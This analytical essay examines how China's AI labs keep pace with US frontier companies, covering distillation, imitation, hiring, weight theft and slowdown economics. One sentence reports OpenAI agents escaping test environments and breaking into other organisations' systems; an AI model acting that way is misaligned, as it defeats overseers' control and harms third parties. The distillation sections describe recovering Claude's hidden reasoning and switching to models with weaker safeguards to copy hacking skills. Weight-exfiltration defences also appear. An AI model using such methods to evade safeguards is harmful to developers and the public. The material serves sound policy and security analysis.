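American security agencies give distillation the most credit. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, calls distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a great deal of data without depending on it.

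Some of the details are also hard to accept. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Only five weeks separated the two releases, and for some of that time American export controls kept customers from using Fable 5.

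In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that distillation very likely accounts for a significant portion of Chinese laboratories' progress because it eases their shortage of compute. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 15 percent, which leaves Chinese laboratories too little for the trial and error that frontier research requires. This is a reasonable argument that distillation has some effect, but it does not distinguish that effect from those of other ways of saving compute.

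Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the effect is smaller. In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they followed so closely. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, she said, but not steal a whole model. She said other factors matter at least as much, including hacking, insider theft and Chinese researchers' own inventions.

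Lambert judged from the February figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. At 10,000 tokens each, they come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen students. Moonshot and MiniMax together may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully, but he doubted that anyone could measure the benefit as a time gap. DeepSeek's July traffic was eighty times its February total, so his judgment about DeepSeek is out of date. In August he still thought that distillation was losing importance, because reinforcement learning now supplies more of a model's final performance. Developers of open reasoning models have also found that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one.

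The history of the gap gives the agencies' claim little support. Most of the narrowing came before or around late 2024, when the agencies say the distillation campaigns began. The gap widened during 2025 while the campaigns continued. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

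The November forecast of a Chinese lag of up to nine months implies that the American lead would grow by at most about four months. This suggests a rough limit on what the leader could win back, since the crackdown on distillation is only one of the causes given in the forecast. In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Interconnected predicts that a complete cut-off would temporarily set back some laboratories, mostly the independent ones, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

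### Stopping it

Anthropic's first defence was to find and ban the accounts. It banned a group of nearly 5,000 that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together, and it asks suspicious users to prove their identity. A large grey market works around these checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who forge identity documents, or travel to poor countries to recruit people to complete the checks in person. Students, professors and programmers buy from them at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. The resellers can afford this partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers, so a laboratory can distil Claude without opening an account.

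Companies also try to make the answers less useful for distillation. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the coded reference attached to each answer, then prompting Claude in a new session to turn the reference back into the original reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to expose the trace.

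The best evidence that such defences work comes from Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable 5's hacking skills. Anthropic says that its safeguards spoiled the results until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A single company's defences may therefore mostly move the problem to its competitors. American companies' lawyers currently advise them to limit what they share, so Toner wants the Justice Department to make clear that they can coordinate against distillation without breaking antitrust law.

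Researchers are working on subtler defences. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reasoning traces so that the answers stayed correct but a student model trained on the traces learned much less. They could also hide a signature that later showed up in the student. The three security agencies similarly recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. How well this works against a determined company is uncertain. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that a defence can look strong or weak depending on how many questions the attacker can ask and how many different prompts it has, and Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak.

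Legal penalties could in theory stop distillation altogether. In the model by Sen and colleagues, if the chance of detection rises with the amount of copying, some finite penalty is always large enough to deter it. But the leader can then charge customers monopoly prices. Where detection is unreliable, the leader can instead release a cheap model distilled from its own best one, which leaves the copier less of the market.

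A penalty also requires a government willing to impose it. In April the White House promised to share information and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had been about to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, but that the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Congress has also taken up bills on the subject, according to a summary of Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026). Lambert objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps a standard technique together with fraud.

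Withholding a model is the surest defence against distillation. Uren thinks the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government lifted at the end of June, would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only by keeping almost everyone else from using the models too. An executive order allows a milder delay, letting the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Elbaum would go further and pay companies to give the armed forces a period of exclusive use. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models, because too much of its business depends on those sales. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of similar ability to Mythos Preview, on general sale about two months after Mythos Preview's limited release.

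## How fast do ideas, staff and stolen files carry a lead to rivals?

Rivals usually need several months to rebuild a leader's idea from public clues, though hiring the leader's staff can shorten the work, so a lead erodes gradually through these routes. A thief who copied a model's weights could have the whole model within hours, which could end the lead without warning.

### Imitation

A laboratory that wants a breakthrough has to spread its effort over many ideas, most of which will fail. Once a competitor announces that one of them works, the laboratory can put its people and chips on that one. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had done it.

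The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. When it won an international contest in late 2020, outsiders knew only the outline of how it worked. It compared related protein sequences using attention, a technique that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter to each other, and it went straight from the sequences to a finished structure. Outsiders did not know the exact architecture, how DeepMind scored errors during training, or its other training methods. A small academic team still built its own version, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months, and published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. The academics had used about half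 as much compute, which may explain part of the gap. But Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 also used its compute more efficiently, so some of the gap probably came from the details that DeepMind had not yet published.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it hid the reasoning itself. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The analyst who made the estimate has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out in February 2025, so if the rumour is right, Anthropic spent most of the five months turning a working method into a finished product. These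 intervals understate OpenAI's lead, because it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

Epoch AI points out that a follower that knows the method must still start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The follower must also run experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy other companies' experimental results.

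Imitation in AI is fast by the standards of older industries. In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets leaked. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Copying it could take much longer. Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* cites a study in which competitors had imitated 60 percent of successful patented innovations within four years. Patents did little to prevent this, raising the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and by only about 7 percent in electronics and machinery.

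Leaks as slow as these would do little harm to a frontier AI company. Leading models usually hold first place for only weeks, so a rival that learned a model's design a year later would be studying something obsolete. Chinese companies are only about five months behind, so either information reaches them much faster than it reached rivals of the firms Mansfield studied, or they work out a lot for themselves.

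A rival also can't always tell from a product how to make it. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) contrasts drugs, which competitors can copy easily if no patent stops them, with vaccines, whose hardest steps are in production and leave no trace in the final product. A closed language model is more like a vaccine, because customers see its answers but not its training data or recipe. The comparison is imperfect because a rival can train its own model on those answers without learning the recipe.

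### Staff movement

Public clues leave out most practical know-how, such as which experiments failed and which settings still work in a very large training run. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Economists call the hiring firm's gain "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms gain technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from employers that have more of it. Some know-how spreads without anyone changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, describes how engineers who needed unpublished information often asked other specialists, and those most likely to have it worked for competitors.

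Many AI researchers changed jobs in 2026. In May, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google lost two of its best-known researchers in the same week in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. By August, a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind were joining Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (The Business Index, 2026). That figure doesn't measure what share of DeepMind's staff leaves.

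Senior people at these companies often stay only a few years. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders had been at OpenAI for two to four years, and infers that every frontier laboratory is constantly taking in new people while losing "operational understanding".

It is hard to tell how much losing researchers hurts a company's position. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reported that Google's models no longer held the top places on leaderboards and that Google was releasing models more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google had already slipped when Shazeer and Jumper left, and researchers may leave a company because it is falling behind.

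Hiring also brings knowledge to whoever is ahead. Shazeer's career is an example. At Google he helped invent the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but he left in 2021 because the company would not release a chatbot he had built. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reports in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) that Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back three years later. He stayed for less than two years. Epoch AI finds that researchers move in both directions between companies with a lot of compute and companies with little, and that the richer companies can pay more. It therefore doubts that staff movement helps followers much more than leaders.

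Most of the well-known staff moves of 2026 were between American companies, so they can shrink one company's lead over another without bringing China closer to the United States. Movement between the two countries has mostly favoured the United States. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China, and Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

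In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that China's large supply of home-trained graduates makes it less vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in the international flow of talent. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security. If he is right, an American policy that drove Chinese researchers home could lose the United States more knowledge than it protected.

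### What a recipe is worth

The value of a departing researcher's knowledge depends on how much secret methods contribute to a model's performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used regression to separate the effects of training compute, improvements shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Developers' own methods explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance, but among the very best models, 80 to 90 percent of performance came from compute.

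So a rival that hired the right people would still need the chips. The study also found large differences between models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from companies building models for different purposes, but it also suggests that developers can't always repeat their own best work, and a single former employee would probably find that even harder.

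The study is weaker evidence about reasoning, the most valuable method that rivals have copied so far. It relies mainly on one multiple-choice benchmark, and its top-scoring model, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model. It also measures compute using only a model's size and the number of tokens in its training data, which are a poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning. Methods may therefore matter more at today's frontier than the 80 to 90 percent figure implies.

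### What the law allows staff to take

California law voids almost all non-compete clauses, so researchers at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can join a competitor without a waiting period. Earlier research summarised in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* found that restrictions on movement materially affect how well firms absorb outside knowledge. The ban therefore probably helps methods spread among Californian laboratories, but it also helps the leader recruit.

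Trade-secret law forbids staff to take confidential files or pass on specific secrets, but lets them use their general knowledge, skill and experience. Companies still rely heavily on this law. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI technologies have relatively little other legal protection.

In the largest test so far, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees who had allegedly taken source code for the chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time. According to Courthouse News, she accepted that several of them took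 confidential information and that two had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. But nothing in the complaint showed that OpenAI had encouraged them. She added that if a new employer were liable for files a recruit had taken earlier, without any claim that it used them, hiring such a person would always be a legal risk.

xAI tried again and lost in June. This time it relied on a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown that he disclosed any secrets in it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) explains, and she barred the company from bringing the claim again. She also held that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over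 Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

A company with better evidence would still have trouble proving that a rival used a stolen secret, because a training method leaves few visible marks on the finished model. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden asks how xAI could ever have proved that OpenAI used one.

Apple is now making a broader claim, though over consumer devices rather than AI models. It sued OpenAI, the hardware start-up OpenAI had bought, and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). It has since said that at least 11 more former employees kept or used such information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). If Apple wins, AI companies may become more careful about what their recruits bring with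 them.

### Theft

Stolen weights would give a rival the product of the leader's whole training effort at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The rival could then run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further. It could also distil the model far more easily than a customer can, because it would have full access to the model.

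*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The measured American lead is only a matter of months, but a thief could gain more than that by taking an unreleased model. If scaling01's forecast of when Chinese companies will match Claude Mythos Preview is right, anyone who had stolen its weights when Anthropic's staff began using it would have gained about a year.

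A rival that stole a leading model would still lack the leader's staff, data and next training run, and would need enough chips to run the model at scale. If the leader kept improving and prevented further theft, it would soon be ahead again. The main exception would be a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because the thief could use it to develop a successor.

Stolen research notes or training code would help a rival less than stolen weights would, because the rival would still have to pay for its own training run.

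As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The closest public precedent is from March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Outside developers soon built many new models from them. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because an intelligence agency would keep a success secret and the victim might never notice. The timing of Chinese releases is slightly better evidence. A Chinese company with stolen frontier weights could have released something close to the American frontier at once, but the best Chinese models have kept arriving months late. A government could still be using a stolen model in secret.

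Much of the discussion of laboratories' security goes back to a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, which introduced five security levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them by the attackers that each level should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
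| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those institutions |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. It adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. People who worry about the American lead mostly have the Chinese state in mind, and protecting the weights from a state that badly wanted them would require SL4 or SL5.

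### What a leader can narrow

A leader has least control over imitation, since it can't sell a product without revealing that the product is possible. It can still publish less and hide its models' reasoning. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which compares open and closed competitions, argues that people who can see the best existing solution can improve it step by step, while everyone else has to beat a solution they can't see. This suggests that secrecy would slow followers. It could also hurt the leader, because the big companies still read academic papers and can learn from open models, and there would be fewer of both if everyone became secretive.

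A leader can slow the loss of know-how through its staff but can't stop it. It can pay them more, or tell each researcher only what the job requires. The second is probably more effective, but it would make the leader's researchers less productive, since they would learn less from each other.

A leader can limit theft more than the spread of ideas or the movement of staff, because it can physically restrict where its model weights go. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building. It would ban direct network connections between enclaves and cap how much data could leave each one over a network. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. If the cap were one megabit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to leak out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect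 Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checks on a model's outputs that would increase the time needed to smuggle out the weights unnoticed from minutes or hours to days or years.

These protections are expensive and slow to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says laboratories could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. Following the SL5 draft would also complicate training a model across several sites, and the draft leaves open how to do it. A company that accepts the keep-moving argument therefore has a reason to delay this work, even though each better model it trains in the meantime is a more valuable target for theft.

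## Does a leaking lead vanish, or settle at a steady size?

A leaking lead tends to settle at a steady size, as long as the leader's own research is faster than its rival's. The rival gains less from copying as the gap narrows, so the gap stops shrinking once copying only just makes up for the rival's slower research. The size of the remaining lead depends on the rate of leakage and the rival's own research speed as well as the leader's.

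### Homegrown and borrowed progress

The measured lags come from years when American companies were developing roughly as fast as they could, so they don't directly show what would happen if those companies slowed down without a deal with China. That question matters most to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*.

They divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, researchers who return from abroad, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work.

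An American slowdown would shrink only some of the derived part. Distillation, stolen methods and help from American models are less useful when those models improve more slowly, but a smuggled chip is just as useful to a Chinese company if the next American model arrives late. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a domestic slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Within the derived part, tilmanr and Schaeffer focus most on distillation, which plausibly matters a lot and which they think is comparatively easy to fix.

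Some people argue both that Chinese companies depend on American models and that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, points out that these beliefs conflict, because a company that depends on copying can't take the lead. The essay acknowledges that the idea of slowing both countries by slowing one is speculation. Testing it would require measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models, which nobody has done.

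### A model of the gap

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. It uses the same rule for copying as *Agreements Have a Clock*. Let *G* be the gap, counted in months of progress at the leader's full speed. The leader moves at speed *v*, where 1 is full speed. The follower moves at its own pace *w*, plus *k* times the gap, which is what it gains by copying. The gap then changes at the rate

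$$\frac{dG}{dt} = v - (w + kG)$$

and stops changing when the two sides move equally fast, at

$$G = \frac{v - w}{k}$$

Suppose the leader moves at full speed (*v* = 1), the follower would move at 0.4 without copying, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month (*k* = 0.1). The gap settles at 6. Copying then supplies 60 percent of the follower's progress, near the bottom of the 58 to 94 percent range that *Agreements Have a Clock* inferred.

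Now the leader slows to 0.7. At first the follower still moves at almost its old speed, so the gap starts to close by 0.3 a month. As the gap shrinks, the follower gains less from copying and slows down too. After a year the gap is 3.9, and it levels off at 3, by which time the follower is also moving at 0.7. If the leader also halves the leakage, the gap returns to 6.

| Leader's speed (*v*) | Leakage (*k*) | Settled gap (*G*) | Rival's delay in calendar months |
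|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 12 | 12 |

The last column is the lead in months, which equals *G* divided by *v* because the follower covers the gap at the speed both sides have settled into. A slowdown shrinks the lead proportionally less in months than in capability. The leader that slows to 0.7, for example, loses half its capability gap but less than a third of its lead in months.

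The delay is (1 − *w*/*v*)/*k*, which can never exceed 1/*k* however fast the leader goes. If a tenth of the gap leaks each month, no leader can be more than ten months ahead. Doubling the leader's speed, if that were possible, would add two months to a six-month lead, while halving the leakage would add six. A leader who wants more time should therefore care more about leaks than about speed, at least with numbers like these.

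If the leader's speed falls below 0.4, the follower eventually passes it through its own research. Even if the leader halted completely, the follower would need about nine months to close a six-month gap.

Plugging leaks may also do less good than halving *k* suggests, because Chinese laboratories could replace some distilled answers with examples written by experts in China, an alternative described in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. If losing access to American models raised the follower's own pace from 0.4 to 0.5, the slower leader in the third row would have a gap of 4 instead of 6.

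### How well the model fits

Since early 2025, the lead seems to have fluctuated around a steady size rather than steadily vanished. China's lag has ranged from a few months to about seven, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models also trail by a roughly constant amount. Epoch tentatively attributes this to an overall compute gap that has not changed much. That fits the model, in which a steady compute ratio would keep the difference between *v* and *w* steady. But the data cover only a few years, and the spread of reasoning models disturbed them. The data also can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as two countries independently improving at the same rate.

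The model fits stolen weights worst, because it treats leakage as gradual, while a theft of weights closes the whole gap at once. With the first row's numbers, the leader would take seven months to regain half the gap, provided nobody stole the next model. A leader with weak security might therefore never reach the steady size.

Copying also takes compute. A follower with few chips may be unable to train on everything it collects. Leakage would then stop rising in proportion to the gap, and a leader that pulls far ahead would keep more of its advantage than the model predicts.

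The model also assumes that the leader's best AI system is publicly available, but customers can distil only what a company sells. The mtslive essay suggests that American companies could keep their lead by releasing new abilities more slowly while slowing their internal research less. That might limit distillation, but it would not protect against theft, and it would keep the most capable systems inside the laboratories without adding time for safety work.

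### Why compute widens the gap

Compute raises the leader's speed relative to the follower's, and it leaks less than any other input. Estimates of the American compute advantage over China range from about fivefold to tenfold. Elbaum's shares of the world's high-end AI compute, quoted earlier, imply a ratio of five to one. The shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), 77 percent for the United States and 12 percent for China, imply a little over six to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay from November 2026, Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts it at ten to one and growing. The estimates use different dates and methods, so the differences between them are weak evidence of a trend.

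Extra compute allows more experiments as well as larger models. Epoch AI notes that most of the compute AI companies buy for research goes into experiments, such as testing whether a new method still works at scale. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute the larger the training run, so they help whoever has the most chips. Wang adds that American companies earn far more revenue and attract researchers, many of them Chinese, partly by offering so much compute to work with. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls this a self-reinforcing cycle and expects the gap to widen if technical trends hold and export controls keep tightening.

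Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale while export controls and a weak domestic chip industry hold China back. It is much less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening.

An expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* believes that completely cutting China off from American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead of years instead of months. In the illustrative model, a leader at full speed could extend its lead from six months to nine, the upper limit Ahmed gave, by cutting leakage by a third. For a two-year lead, leakage would have to fall by three-quarters, or by two-thirds if chip controls also halved the rival's own pace. A lead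 of years therefore looks possible only if nearly every control works.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader can also pull away by using its models to do research. Suppose each side's research speeds up in proportion to how capable its own models are. The leader's extra speed is then proportional to the gap, and if *a* is the strength of the effect, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (v - w) + (a - k)G$$

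The gap still settles if *a* is smaller than *k*, but at a larger size. With *a* at 0.05 and the other numbers as in the first row of the table, it settles at 12 instead of 6. If *a* is at least as large as *k*, the gap keeps growing.

A leader whose work leaks quickly needs a much stronger research boost from its own models before its lead starts to compound. This complicates the advice to hurry towards self-improvement, because a company with poor security may get there and find that its rival has too.

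Nobody has measured *a* well. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from AI-assisted research were noticeable at most, but it expected that to change within a few years and thought the gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed fixed. Three months later, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for a way to slow automated research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reads their letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. Employees see more than outsiders do, though "close" could mean several things.

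Some slowdown designs could directly weaken this effect. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. A leader under that rule would get less of a boost from being ahead, while a Chinese company not bound by it could use its newest model at once.

### What an American slowdown would cost

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026), Parrack tries to put numbers on this. He defines slowing down as holding research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while people keep using AI as widely as before. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) similarly propose moving compute from research to serving customers.

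Parrack starts from a nine-to-one American advantage over China in national compute. Because American compute is spread over many companies, each has a smaller advantage, and he puts a leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. That is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed.

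With these figures, the American company could match the Chinese company's research speed using 29 percent of its own compute. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, which would take 57 percent of its compute and make its research about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack says the second option would let the lead grow while leaving the rest of the compute for safety and security.

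The lead would grow if Chinese companies relied only on their own research, but they also copy. Parrack's ratio implies a Chinese pace of about 0.53 times the American company's full speed. In the illustrative model, with leakage set so that the gap at full speed is six months, the gap would shrink to just under three months if the American company spent 57 percent of its compute on research. To keep the gap at six, the company would have to cut leakage by about half. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can distil or steal it, and he counts time to secure the laboratories among the benefits of slowing down. But slowing down then has the result he hopes for only if the security work succeeds.

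He also argues that a slowdown might reduce speed only a little. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that. One company's experience is weak evidence that a steadier pace leads to faster progress overall, but it does show that a company trying to go at full speed may not achieve it.

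Parrack's case is stronger for the use of AI than for research. He says that even if Chinese models drew level, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against each attacker. If China put half its compute into research and American companies together matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China. Several American companies would probably each want their own research programme, but even if four of them each matched China's whole research budget, the ratio would still be 14. RAND similarly says that China lacks the compute to deploy AI broadly and to experiment with as many approaches as the United States does.

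### Three objections

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By his own figures, this is a serious problem. Pooling would erase the American company's 3.5-fold advantage if its Chinese counterpart held less than about 29 percent of China's compute. If the counterpart held a fifth, a Chinese national project would have five times its compute, and the American company would be behind. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also treats the compute in a single project as what matters, and on that view China could catch up by concentrating its chips.

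The United States could respond by pooling too, which would restore the nine-to-one ratio and, by the square-root rule, make its research about three times as fast as China's. But its leading companies are competitors, and they already limit what they share for fear of antitrust law. Pooling would also have a drawback for China, since many of the same chips serve its companies' customers.

Export controls might also fail while the United States is going slowly. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports Alexander's view that export policy could leave the American compute advantage anywhere between 1.7-fold and 30-fold, whereas safety regulation adds at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs. Under the square-root rule, a 30-fold advantage makes research about five and a half times as fast, and a 1.7-fold advantage only 1.3 times as fast. At the lower figure,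 a leader would have to work at close to full speed to stay ahead at all. Anthropic describes a similar outcome in the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, where Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

This objection is a better argument for enforcing the controls than for going fast, because without them even a leader at full speed would lose most of its advantage. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's main chipmaker, will still be making expensive chips behind the frontier, partly because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China would then depend partly on smuggling. A slowdown that relied on the compute ratio would be much riskier in the 2030s if Chinese factories had caught up by then.

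The United States might still lose its lead by accident and watch China pull ahead. In the illustrative model, the gap takes about seven months after a slowdown to move halfway to its new size, which leaves time to notice. A company that slowed down by moving compute to other uses would still own the chips and could move them back. But the lead is hard to measure. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K3's lag was four months wide, so a leader that let its lead shrink to three months might not know whether it still had one. Neither government can see the other side's unreleased models. A mistake would be hardest to reverse once AI did most of the research, because a rival that got ahead could then start to pull away for the same reason the leader had hoped to.

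## When does fear of being beaten make firms move too early?

Fear of being beaten makes firms move too early when going first pays well, the rivals are nearly level, and neither can commit to waiting. *Preemption* means moving earlier than one otherwise would to avoid being beaten. Economists study it with *preemption games*, in which each player chooses when to make a move that gets cheaper over time but pays more to whoever makes it first. In the simplest game, two rivals move earlier and earlier to beat each other, until going first is worth no more than going second. This result depends on several conditions, some of which are doubtful for AI.

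### Two firms and a falling cost

Firms often wait years before they adopt a better technology. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking that dates from 1949. The first major American producer adopted it in 1964. Only 12 percent of American steel capacity used it in 1968, but 80 percent did by 1980. One reason to wait is that new equipment usually gets cheaper. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, weighed that saving against the profits a firm loses if its rival adopts first.

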